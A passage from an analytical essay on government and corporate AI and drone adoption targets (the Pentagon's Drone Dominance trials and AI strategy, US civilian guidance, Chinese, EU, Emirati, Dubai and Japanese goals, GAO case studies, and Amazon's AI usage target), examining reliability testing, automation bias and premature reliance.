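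This selection method is an improvement on Replicator's, in which senior officials chose from nominations. Soldiers like those who will use the drones score them, and in Gauntlet 1 they had only a two-hour training session, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. A drone that only its designers can fly would therefore score badly.

The trials have much less influence on how many drones the Pentagon buys. Travis Metz, the program's manager, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) that his team had posted quantities and prices in advance so that companies would know there was a market. The quantity for the first phase was already 30,000 drones before anyone flew in the trials. Because the trials rank drones against each other, the best of a poor field would still get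 orders unless officials also set a minimum score. DIU, which helps run the trials, is also responsible for making the program succeed, and after the cuts to independent testing, fewer outsiders can question the results.

The published results contain very little about failure rates. Officials announced that troops had flown 1,858 sorties in Gauntlet 2 and that all 11 models in the long-range test had reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of drones in Gauntlet 1 had reached 10 kilometers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). These figures do not show that reliability rose from 24 to 100 percent.

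A model "made it to 15 km" if it got there once. One that succeeds on a quarter of its flights has a more than 99 percent chance of getting there at least once in 20 attempts. The 24 percent is also ambiguous. It equals six out of 25, the number of companies the Pentagon invited to Gauntlet 1, so it may be a share of models rather than flights. The drones almost certainly improved, since they flew farther in a harder test, but a platoon leader would need to know how many of the 1,858 sorties failed, and why.

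Officials planned to hold another trial, Gauntlet 2.5, for "bomber" drones in October 2026. They expect to start Gauntlet 3 in spring 2027 and finish the competition that fall. The 60,000 drones they decided to buy after Gauntlet 2 bring the planned total to about 90,000, less than half the goal.

The results so far also provide more evidence about unmanned aircraft than about autonomous ones, because companies that had to perform by a fixed date mostly left the difficult judgments to people. Skycutter, a British company, won Gauntlet 1 with a drone that a pilot can steer through a fiber-optic cable, which enemies cannot jam. Neros's winning drone in Gauntlet 2 can fly itself to its target, but only after an operator has selected the target.

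### The case for fielding drones that often fail

Defenders of these programs argue that expendable drones should not have to meet the standards for a truck or a fighter. A $5,000 drone carries no crew, and the Army can launch another if it crashes. The enemy may also have to fire a far more expensive interceptor at it. General David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, told the Brookings audience that troops should get a "60% solution" quickly, because they will find out what works and report back.

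Ukraine is the best evidence for this approach. Allen, who had worked on Ukrainian issues for the Pentagon, said that Ukrainian forces updated their drones' software in days or weeks, while the department typically took months or years. Skycutter developed its winning drone with a Ukrainian partner that had learned from combat, and they beat many competitors without that experience. The partner makes 123,000 drones a month, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026), and Skycutter's representative called many rival designs overengineered.

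Waiting also has a downside, because a brigade without drones can't train with them or learn to defend against them. Owen West, who ran Drone Dominance with Metz, told senators that the major risk was "risk aversion".

The argument about numbers is mathematical. Suppose each drone has a chance p of hitting its target, so it misses with probability 1 − p. If k drones fail independently of one another, they all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one hits is therefore:

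1 − (1 − p)^k

If each drone has a 50 percent chance of hitting, five drones have a 97 percent chance of at least one hit. If each has only a 25 percent chance, 11 drones have a 96 percent chance of at least one hit. At $5,000 each, the 11 drones cost $55,000, roughly half the price of one Switchblade 600, although the Switchblade is a larger weapon with a longer range.

A lower reliability standard also takes fewer trials to verify. By the zero-failure rule, testers need 299 straight successes to show that a truck is 99 percent reliable, but only five to show that a drone works at least half the time. Requiring years of testing before anyone may use such a weapon would be a mistake.

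All of this depends on the drones failing independently, and jamming can break that assumption. Suppose the enemy's jamming stops every drone on a fraction c of missions. The chance of at least one hit becomes:

(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

Here p is the chance of a hit when the jamming does not work. The unit's chance of success cannot exceed 1 − c, however many drones it launches. In each column below, a single drone hits its target half the time, but the reasons for failure differ between columns.

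| Drones launched | All failures independent | Jamming stops all drones on 30% of missions | Jamming causes every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% | 50% |

If testers fly drones one at a time and report an average success rate of 50 percent, they cannot tell these columns apart. To do that, they have to launch groups together under the same jamming and record how often the whole group fails.

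Shared failures are a practical danger as well as a mathematical one. Bryan Clark warned Congress in 2023, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, that China's military fields electronic warfare systems that target important American networks. The Pentagon has responded by making the trials harder. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II*, the second phase of Drone Dominance includes continuous electronic warfare. This testing is probably the program's most valuable feature, though a Chinese jammer may not behave like the one at Fort Carson.

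Buying different kinds of drone helps more than buying more of the same kind. If jamming stops radio-controlled drones, those controlled by cable and those that guide themselves over the last stretch of the flight can keep flying. Drone Dominance currently gets some protection from buying from many companies. But West and Metz plan to cut the number of companies receiving orders from about 12 in the first phase to between three and five in the last, as the quantities rise. That should lower the price but also put more of the force at risk from any one fault.

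The formula also favors the drones by counting a single hit as success. That standard suits an infantry squad facing one tank. But the commander of U.S. forces in the Pacific has spoken of using drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" for an invasion fleet, which would take many hits in a short time. If jamming works on the day of the invasion, good average performance over the year won't make up for it.

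The argument from Ukraine also needs qualifying, because Ukrainian units see within hours which drones fail and tell the makers, whereas an American brigade may fly a few dozen in an exercise and send back a list of problems. West and Metz plan to connect the winning companies with frontline test units so the companies can improve their designs weekly or monthly, which should help. Even so, a witness told the House Armed Services Committee in 2023 that attritable drones would probably need several rounds of prototyping before they made a significant difference in the Pacific. An early purchase of a few hundred drones would provide much of that experience. Orders for tens of thousands do more to build up factories, but they could leave the services with a large stock of outdated drones, because the design improves every six months.

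An unreliable drone is safer to field if it is expendable, but not necessarily safer to rely on. A unit that loses all its drones to jamming can still stop a tank if it has kept its anti-tank missiles. Pentagon officials say that Replicator is meant to supplement larger weapons, and there is no public evidence that units have given them up. However, in June 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to identify programs that would be cheaper or more lethal if unmanned systems replaced them. Replacing those programs could remove the fallback that makes frequent drone failures tolerable.

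## Whether national AI adoption goals create the same pressure

Governments now set adoption goals for AI software as well as for drones. Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so people can start using it within days of its release, and these goals could change how an institution works much faster than the one-third goal of 2000 did.

The Department of War (2026) issued the most forceful of these national goals in January 2026, in an AI strategy signed by Hegseth. In April 2025, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told civilian agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping minimum safeguards, in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, sets China's targets. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid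 unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the United Arab Emirates' plan, announced in April 2026, to move half of its government to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. The European Union set its goal in 2022, when it adopted its Digital Decade program. Dubai and Japan also have goals for self-driving transport.

| Goal | What it counts | By when | Who is bound | What follows a miss | Evidence of reliability |
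|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI strategy | Speed of delivery, use of AI tools, "mission impact" | New models within 30 days of release | All military departments and commands | Tools with poor figures can lose funding | No requirement |
| US civilian guidance | No number | Safeguards by April 2026 | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Agency must stop a high-impact use without safeguards | Testing before high-impact use, but no pass mark |
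| China's AI Plus | "Penetration" of smart devices and agents: over 70%, then over 90% | 2027 and 2030 | Ministries and local governments | Nothing stated | General safety clauses |
| EU Digital Decade | 75% of businesses using AI, cloud computing or big data | 2030 | Member states | Recommendations, no fine | None in the goal itself |
| Emirati government agents | 50% of sectors, services and operations | April 2028 | Ministers and agency heads | Weaker performance assessment | Rollout follows assessments, with no threshold |
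| Dubai transport | 25% of trips | 2030 | City transport authority | Nothing stated | Phased testing |
| Japan transport | Places with driverless services: about 50, then over 100 | Fiscal years 2025 and 2027 | National and local government | Nothing stated | A permit for each driverless service |

The Emirati goal and the Pentagon's strategy come closest to quotas, because both attach a consequence to slow adoption. The Emirati announcement does not specify what consequences a minister would face for a poor assessment.

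### Goals that count almost any use

China's targets are the largest and the vaguest. The State Council does not say whether the 70 and 90 percent refer to people, companies or new devices. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* found no guidance on how officials will measure penetration.

The State Council's list of devices includes phones, cars, home appliances and wearables, so manufacturers could meet much of the adoption goal by building AI into new products. If people replace their phones every three years and every new phone comes with an AI assistant, about two thirds of the phones in use will have one after two years. That would raise the adoption count even if nobody opened the assistants or relied on AI.

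Businesses can also easily meet the European goal without AI. One that runs its accounts on a cloud service counts toward the 75 percent. The European Commission also compares AI use alone with the 75 percent figure, and that gap is much wider. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20 percent of businesses with ten or more staff used AI in 2025.

The Emirati goal covers half of "sectors, services, and operations", which are three different things to count. Suppose a ministry offers 100 services and the 50 least popular bring in 5 percent of its applications. If the target counts services, the ministry could reach it by moving those 50 to agents while people still handled 95 percent of applications. Some government bodies are aiming higher, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

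Goals this loose are less dangerous than they sound, because an institution under pressure can meet them with uses that do little harm when they fail, such as shortening emails. They become more dangerous when leaders want agents to make decisions, as the Emirati leaders do, or when someone's budget depends on the adoption figure.

### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

Hegseth's strategy requires the Pentagon's AI office to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a primary criterion for buying models. Hegseth also gave the office 90 days to write a benchmark for "model objectivity", by which he means the absence of ideological tuning, but he did not ask for a benchmark for accuracy or reliability.

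The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, alongside contracting and hiring rules. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* covers a speech in which Hegseth said the Pentagon now treated these barriers, including test and evaluation, as "operational risks".

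The board cannot override Congress, and Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, points out that the 30-day rule arrived at the same time as binding provisions in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. But much of the Pentagon's testing regime is its own policy, including the 2023 directive that requires proof that autonomous weapons work under realistic conditions. The strategy does not exempt that directive from the board's power.

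Thirty days may be enough to test a model for office work. If an expert takes ten minutes to check each answer, checking the 299 straight successes needed to show 99 percent reliability takes about 50 hours. Showing the same reliability for the self-driving truck required six months on the road. Showing 99.9 percent for the office model would take about 500 hours, which three experts could finish within the month.

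However, those 299 answers are evidence only about the task that the testers chose. The strategy covers GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff, and Agent Network, a battle-management project that extends to the steps for attacking a target. A model that summarizes 299 memos correctly may still confuse a school with a barracks. Each use needs its own test, and every test must be repeated for each new model. If a supplier releases four models a year, the experts will have to repeat this work four times, and the department's division for trustworthy AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

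Hegseth responds that use in the field is the best test. He wants operators to try AI tools and report back within days, so that developers can correct faults quickly. This is a sensible way to find common faults in software that is easy to correct, but a poor way to find a rare fault in a targeting tool, because operators may not know that the tool's answer was wrong until after the strike.

He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not estimate either. The claim may well be true of a tool for drafting supply requests, but it is harder to believe of every system in the department, and the strategy does not distinguish between them.

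### Testing rules for civilian agencies

Vought set no numerical AI adoption target for civilian agencies. He required them to publish strategies for removing barriers to AI, but also gave them a year to put seven safeguards in place for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. An agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight, let people appeal, and collect feedback. It must stop any high-impact use that lacks these safeguards.

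Some of the details address premature reliance directly. Vought presumes that translation is high-impact when the result is legally binding or directly informs a decision, which would cover a ministry that bought a program for skimming newspapers and later used it on treaties. Agencies must also plan to reassess a system after any significant modification, which Vought defines to include a change in what people use it for. Someone from the same agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment.

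The rules have gaps. Vought requires a test but sets no pass mark, so an agency could test a benefits tool, find it wrong in one case out of ten, write a plan for reducing the risk and deploy it. Pilots of limited size and duration are exempt as long as the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and applies the safeguards where practicable. The officer can also waive a safeguard that would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver, so in principle anyone can check how often this happens.

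The chief AI officers have a conflict of interest because they must promote adoption while also deciding on waivers and certifying pilots. A White House fact sheet that MeriTalk quotes describes them as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". An advocate can still refuse a bad system, but this description strongly suggests that the White House values promotion more than oversight.

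Vought's memo excludes AI in national security systems, so most of the military's riskiest uses fall outside it. Congress made a similar distinction in the defense act of 2000, when it demanded proof for a crewed fighter but not for unmanned vehicles. Civilian agencies must test a program that helps decide on a housing loan, but the Pentagon's strategy doesn't require a test for one that helps plan an attack.

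### How a goal reaches the person who decides

A national adoption target affects a deployment only if it changes what some official expects to gain or lose. In the Emirates, few steps separate the target from the officials. Each federal body has formed a team under its minister or head, and each team has to convert at least half of the body's services and operations to AI, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The cabinet judges these ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI. Middle East AI News' *UAE creates federal government AI* reported that 50 federal bodies began 90-day sprints in June to build their own agents.

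A manager in one of those sprints would find it hard to collect evidence of reliability. If the developers take 60 days to build an agent that audits tax returns, 30 days remain for testing. A taxpayer who appeals against a wrong audit may wait longer than that for an answer, so the manager will learn of some of the agent's mistakes only after the sprint ends. Testing the agent on old returns with known outcomes would help a great deal, but the published framework doesn't require it.

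The same teams also choose the indicators for judging the change. The framework allows a minister who wants to look fast to pick the number of agents launched, and a more careful one to pick the share of decisions upheld on appeal.

The November 2026 strategy also sets a target for quality. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government wants to make its work 90 percent more accurate, and that people and AI systems will continuously audit an "Agent Control Tower" that supervises the agents. An office that already gets 95 out of 100 decisions right cannot become 90 percent more accurate, so the target presumably means 90 percent fewer mistakes, which for that office would be one in 200 decisions instead of one in 20. To show that an agent meets this rate with 95 percent confidence, auditors would have to check 598 of its decisions and find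 no mistakes. That is quite feasible for a busy service, and requiring it before each launch would make the Emirati goal much safer.

At the Pentagon, the pressure comes from funding. The AI office has to measure how much people use each system and how much it helps the mission, and leaders will base funding decisions mainly on those figures. Usage is easy to count from server logs, while the effect on a mission is hard to measure, so usage will probably count for more. The AI office also ranks projects by speed and impact and reports every month to the deputy secretary. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed too. A colonel planning an exercise therefore has a reason to include an AI tool whether or not it is ready, although an exercise is a fairly safe place to discover a tool's problems.

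Civilian agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. A long inventory looks like progress, which might tempt an agency to pad it. But each high-impact use requires tests, assessments and monitoring, so an agency that wants a longer list will find it easier to add trivial uses than risky ones. Steering hurried agencies toward uses where failure matters least may be the most useful effect of Vought's safeguards.

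China's State Council put its planning commission in charge of coordinating the AI Plus policy and told each region to adapt it to local conditions. The AI Plus text sets no share for individual provinces. Later plans include targets that are easier to count, such as the 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" in the CSET translation, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. Chinese local officials have long won promotion partly by meeting targets from above, so they may well compete to produce model factories. This is an inference from how the system usually works, because the AI Plus text does not mention evaluations of officials.

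The European goal puts little pressure on companies to deploy AI that doesn't work, because it hardly involves the people who decide on deployments. Governments send plans to Brussels and statisticians survey companies, but neither will contact a bakery owner in Portugal about not using AI. The goal may still lead to subsidies and training.

### Self-driving services and slipping dates

Dubai wants a quarter of all trips to be autonomous by 2030. The ITU's *Dubai’s self-driving transport strategy* mentions train control and a rail network with 53 stations, so the share appears to include trains as well as cars. Dubai's metro has run without drivers since 2009, so a new line could add far more to the total than robotaxis do. This makes the goal safer, because the city can meet much of it with mature technology.

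The robotaxis still add very little to the count. In August 2026, in a city of nearly four million people, the fleet had 144 vehicles, 48 of them active, and completed about 50 trips a day, or roughly one per active car, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai accelerates autonomous mobility as Robotaxi hits 4 million km*.

Madhyamam's *Dubai Robotaxi trips pass 7,600 as driverless mobility gathers pace* reports 7,613 passenger trips and more than 4 million kilometers since launch. That is about 525 kilometers per trip, much farther than anyone travels across Dubai, so the cars must have covered most of that distance without passengers. The transport authority seems to have focused on testing rather than on raising the number of trips.

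The testing is still too limited to support a claim about serious crashes. If the cars had covered all 4 million kilometers without a serious crash, the rule for failures over time would support an average of only about 1.3 million kilometers between such crashes. Human drivers in the United States cover well over 100 million kilometers for each fatal crash. Officials also cite a 97 percent satisfaction rate, but passengers can't judge a fault that appears once in 10,000 trips.

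Dubai's first robotaxis carried safety drivers, whom the city planned to remove by early 2026, according to *Robotaxis hit Dubai streets in pilot launch*. In August, Dubai Eye 103.8's *Dubai advances autonomous mobility as robotaxi travel tops 4 million km* still described the tests as preparation for removing the drivers, so the date seems to have slipped while testing continued. The authority that runs the program also licenses the cars, so the delay did not require anyone outside it to intervene.

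Japan separates setting deployment targets from issuing permits more clearly. Its government aimed for driverless services in about 50 places by fiscal year 2025 and more than 100 by fiscal year 2027. Since April 2023, an operator has needed a permit to run a service without a driver. The prefecture's public safety commission, which supervises the police and has no responsibility for the target, issues these permits. By the spring of 2025, a year before the first deadline, fewer than a dozen places had permits. In Eiheiji, the town with the first permit, a driverless cart touched a parked bicycle in October 2023, and the operator suspended the service for several months.

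Both cases fit the idea that when a service needs safety approval, its deadline slips rather than its safety standards. They don't prove it, because the technology, the cost or a shortage of customers might have delayed the services anyway. The need for approval at least meant that officials who were behind schedule could not catch up just by removing the drivers.

Government software rarely needs a comparable approval. The nearest US equivalent is the authorization to operate, a security review that an agency completes before connecting a system to its network. Hegseth's strategy also lists these authorizations as blockers.

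### Thirteen federal AI purchases

The best evidence on how hurry affects AI purchases comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). GAO examined 13 acquisitions at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. It reviewed 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials in charge. GAO chose the acquisitions for variety, so they do not show how common any problem is.

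In the closest case to a deadline cutting into testing, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a generative AI tool to help communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. Officials found that they could not meet key deadlines if they awarded a new contract, so they used an existing one. Because that contract limited the terms they could add, they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

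Officials in that case had a deadline to meet, chose a faster contract, and lost the right to demand a test. Each of these steps is documented, but the deadlines were for the project rather than for an AI quota, and GAO does not report that the tool gave anyone bad advice.

The Defense Department also put speed first in its Maven program, which uses AI to pick out possible targets in satellite and aerial images for people to assess. To get new capabilities as quickly as possible, the department funded the program without well-defined requirements. Officials later found they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliveries, because the contracts did not say what the vendors owed. This was premature commitment, which the program has partly corrected by writing performance measures into later contracts. Officials also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before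 buying on a larger scale.

Other cases show that an agency can drop an AI system with little difficulty. VA paid for a system that read veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, but decided that it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost and retired it in January 2023, before it entered production. FEMA retired a tool that estimated damage to buildings from aerial images. The tool struggled to distinguish types of dwelling, and officials expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. FEMA had nevertheless extended the vendor's contract for another year before retiring it.

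FEMA's staff did not record what they had learned about the building tool's mistakes, and VA's staff did not record lessons from the suicide prevention system, even though VA was buying other AI for the same purpose. None of the four agencies required officials to collect such lessons, but all four accepted GAO's recommendation to start. Until they do, nobody can tell from their records whether rushed purchases fail more often than slower ones.

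GAO's interviews also support the case for hurrying. VA leaders said that a contract can take two years to award, and by then what the agency is buying is no longer innovative. This complaint is serious for commercial AI models, because the product VA chose at the start might no longer be on sale.

The study's contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before Vought's memo and Hegseth's strategy, so it cannot show their effects. It does show that agencies were adopting AI quickly before then. Federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to the government's chief information officer.

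### The comparison with the goal of 2000

The main similarity between the old and new goals is that neither includes a standard for reliability. Under the goal Congress set in 2000, an unmanned vehicle counted no matter how often it broke down. An AI agent that wrongly flags one tax return in five could count toward the Emirati target of half as much as an accurate agent does, unless the ministry's indicators exclude it.

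Hegseth also shares Warner's belief that his own institution is too slow. Both had some evidence, but both pushed for adoption instead of finding out which delays were useful. A two-year wait for a signature and a two-month test both delay a project, but only the test provides evidence of whether the system works.

Rivalry with other states is a larger part of the case for today's goals than it was of Warner's case for the goal he proposed. Hegseth calls military AI a race, China wants to "take the lead", and the Emirati cabinet wants to be the first government in the world to use agents so widely. Leaders who have publicly described adoption as a race will find it embarrassing to announce a delay. But rivalry also makes it harder to attribute any haste to the goals, because governments that feared falling behind would probably have hurried without them.

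The biggest difference is that AI products already exist. In 2000 nobody could buy an unmanned bomber that could get through working air defenses, and the Army needed years of costly development to find out that Future Combat Systems would not be ready on time. An official today can learn within an hour whether a chatbot summarizes complaints well. Because trials are cheap, an institution can also reject a product before committing much money to it, as VA did.

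An AI system that is cheap to try can still be expensive to use. When the Army sought AI to improve targeting on the XM30 infantry vehicle, it received proposals with license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused, but it would have been in a much weaker position to do so if it had already built the vehicle around that software.

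Easy reversal has a similar limit, because an agency can switch off a program in a minute only if somebody can still do the work. Hegseth wants units to redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when people first wrote them, and the Emirates plans to redesign government policies and processes around what AI can do. These changes may bring most of the benefit, since adding a chatbot to an old procedure often saves little time, but they also remove the fallback. A tax office that has reassigned its auditors and thrown out its manual procedure cannot return to them as soon as it discovers a fault in the agent.

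At worst, the 2000 goal encouraged the Army to commit money early. The new goals mostly concern software that is ready to distribute, often at little cost. They therefore carry less risk of premature commitment and more risk of premature reliance, particularly where a goal rewards heavy use or calls for agents that make decisions on their own.

### Documented cases and inferences

GAO's study and the Emirati, Chinese and Pentagon documents describe no case in which an agency deployed an unreliable AI system early to meet a national adoption goal. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the Pentagon's strategy and the Emirati goal are less than a year old, the contracts GAO studied predate both, and an institution that has rushed a deployment has little reason to publicize it.

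GAO documents other kinds of haste, in which FEMA lost its right to demand testing and Maven lacked requirements. These cases show that time pressure can weaken the evidence behind an AI purchase. The claim that a national percentage target creates the same pressure is an inference. It is most plausible in the Emirates, where the same minister faces the deadline, leads the conversion team and helps choose the indicators. It is also plausible at the Pentagon, where funding depends on usage, but much less so in Europe.

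The first Emirati agents show how hard it is to go further. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* describes a retreat in May 2026 where the government launched four of them, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The cabinet had announced its goal only about a month earlier. Developers had probably started work well before the announcement, rather than rushing to build the agents after it. In that case the goal might have affected the date of the launch, or just the publicity around it.

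Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that the goal was still in force in late November, when 17 partners joined the government's platform for agents. Better evidence may come soon from Mira, an AI assistant for public services. The government plans to open it in March 2027, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026), and Faisal reports that it is due to cover every government service by the end of that year. If officials delay the services where Mira makes too many mistakes past that deadline, the promised performance assessments are working. If every service launches on time, Mira's error rates will show whether they were ready.

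## How required use turns into reliance

A ministry or company can order its staff to use an AI system, but the harm the system does depends on how they treat its answers. A tax office's usage figures are the same whether its auditors read each of an agent's findings and correct the bad ones, which takes some time, or approve the findings unread, which leaves taxpayers with wrong bills.

Managers can weaken checking by rewarding staff for using the system regardless of the result, or by demanding so much output that nobody has time to check. They can also remove the staff, skills or equipment needed to do the job without the system.

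### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The standard terms come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They defined use as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is relying on it too little, as when a pilot ignores a warning system that works. Abuse is designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the effect on the people doing it. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

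A usage target makes use less voluntary, but the target isn't necessarily abuse. A manager can require staff to try a tool every week and still give them time to check its output.

Automation bias is a common form of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem the system failed to flag. A customs officer might open a harmless crate because the software flagged it, or wave through a suspicious one because the software did not.

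Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and attributed the bias to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). Laziness is a less common explanation. Someone with several jobs to do will naturally pay more attention to the ones most likely to go wrong, and a system that is right 97 times out of 100 gives its operator little reason to check the next answer closely. Language models make this harder because they give advice on many subjects in the same voice, so a user who can't check a particular subject can't easily tell good advice from bad.

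### How often people accept wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants first made their own identification, then saw advice and could change their answer. The 1,592 members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Military training may explain the difference, but so may West Point's careful selection of students.

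Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. This supports the case for adoption targets, since it suggests that disuse is a real problem and that some staff need to be pushed to use the systems.

Experts also accept wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI from one side of a 25 percent threshold to the other. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, so the advice left them slightly worse at judging which side of the threshold a sample was on. The 38 cases are about 7 percent of all assessments, but the AI was right in many of the 560, so the rate was higher among those where it was wrong.

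These rates probably understate the problem in offices, because both experiments asked people for their own judgment first. A clerk who opens a case and finds the AI's answer already filled in may never form a judgment of their own. The experiments also can't show what happens after a year of mostly correct answers.

### What weaker checking does

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 30 of them wrong. Reviewers look at every decision and catch 80 percent of the errors, so 6 get through. A year later the software has not changed, but the reviewers are busier and trust it more. They now catch only 40 percent of the errors, so 18 get through each day.

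In general, if a system makes N decisions with error rate e, and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, the number that get through is:

N × e × (1 − c)

| Share of errors caught | Errors caught per day | Errors that get through | Error rate that managers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 6 | 2.4% |
| 40% | 12 | 18 | 1.2% |

The last column is the most troubling because managers usually learn about errors from the people who catch them. When checking gets worse, managers hear about fewer errors, so the system appears to improve. A manager who sees the recorded error rate fall by half might reasonably cut reviewers, which would let still more errors through.

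Less checking is sometimes the right decision. If the developers cut the system's error rate to 0.5 percent, only 5 errors a day would get through without reviewers, fewer than in the original arrangement. The office would first need evidence of the new error rate, such as 598 correct decisions in a row, which would show it with 95 percent confidence. Without that evidence, the office would be relying on the system prematurely even if the system had improved.

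### Amazon's target for AI use

The best-known company target is Amazon's. In July 2025, Amazon launched Kiro, a coding tool that can carry out tasks by itself. Its leaders then set a goal of 80 percent weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A developer counted toward the target by using AI once a week, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Someone who asked Kiro one question a week and ignored the answer would therefore count.

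In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, failed for 13 hours. The Financial Times blamed the company's AI tools. According to TechRadar's summary of the story, the newspaper's sources said the tools had the same permissions as human workers, but their output did not get the approval that human work normally gets.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the incident affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It also said that no customer had contacted the company about the incident, and called the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

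These accounts differ more about blame than about what happened. An AI tool can only damage a live service if somebody has given it access, so the access settings and the tool could both have contributed. In response, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that engineers could previously get that access without a colleague's check. Neither account connects the outage to the 80 percent goal, and the engineer might have used the tool the same way without that goal.

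A separate incident looks more like automation bias. After reports that AI-written code had caused outages on Amazon's shopping site, Amazon said that none of the incidents involved such code. In one of them, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon maintained that the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let one team's error spread too far. That is a fair point about limiting damage, but the engineer still acted on the advice without noticing it was wrong.

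The clearest effect of measuring AI use at Amazon was that some employees faked it. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in May that employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their counts of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A leaderboard ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Amazon said these figures would not affect performance reviews, but several employees believed managers were watching them, according to Tom's Hardware. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

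Amazon closed one of the leaderboards, KiroRank, that month. A senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, told staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. A company spokesperson called KiroRank an informal tracker that a group of employees built, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026).

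Goodhart's law predicts this cheating, but it is weak evidence that targets cause premature reliance. The reports come from unnamed employees, so it's unclear how common the cheating was. People who invent pointless tasks also don't depend on the results. Their cheating wastes money, but the main danger is that executives who see high usage may conclude that the tool has proved reliable and that they can cut the staff who used to do the work. A token count probably encourages premature reliance more than a measure of weekly use does, because it rewards employees for handing over more work than they have time to read.

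### One usage rate covers very different risks

Even accurate usage figures combine tasks that AI does well with tasks that it does badly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the reliability of leading models varies enormously by task. It cites HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which such models made up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and to as many as 94 percent of questions about things that do not exist. Newer models may well do better, but a wide gap between tasks would still matter.

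Suppose two teams each give AI agents 100 tasks a week. The agents fail on 20 of the first team's tasks and 75 of the second team's, because the second team's work suits them less. A usage dashboard would show the same usage for both teams. If managers pressed both to use agents more, the second team would have far more failed work to catch.

An office could also switch to a less reliable model without its usage rate changing. Reviewers who had learned to trust the old model might then check the new one's output just as lightly.

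### When reviewers have no time

Output quotas can weaken checking even if nobody trusts the system more than before. If each decision takes two minutes to check, checking 1,000 a day takes about 33 hours, or a little more than four full-time reviewers. If a manager doubles the output without hiring anyone, each decision gets one minute. Approving an answer, which takes a click, also usually counts the same toward a quota as correcting it, which may take ten minutes.

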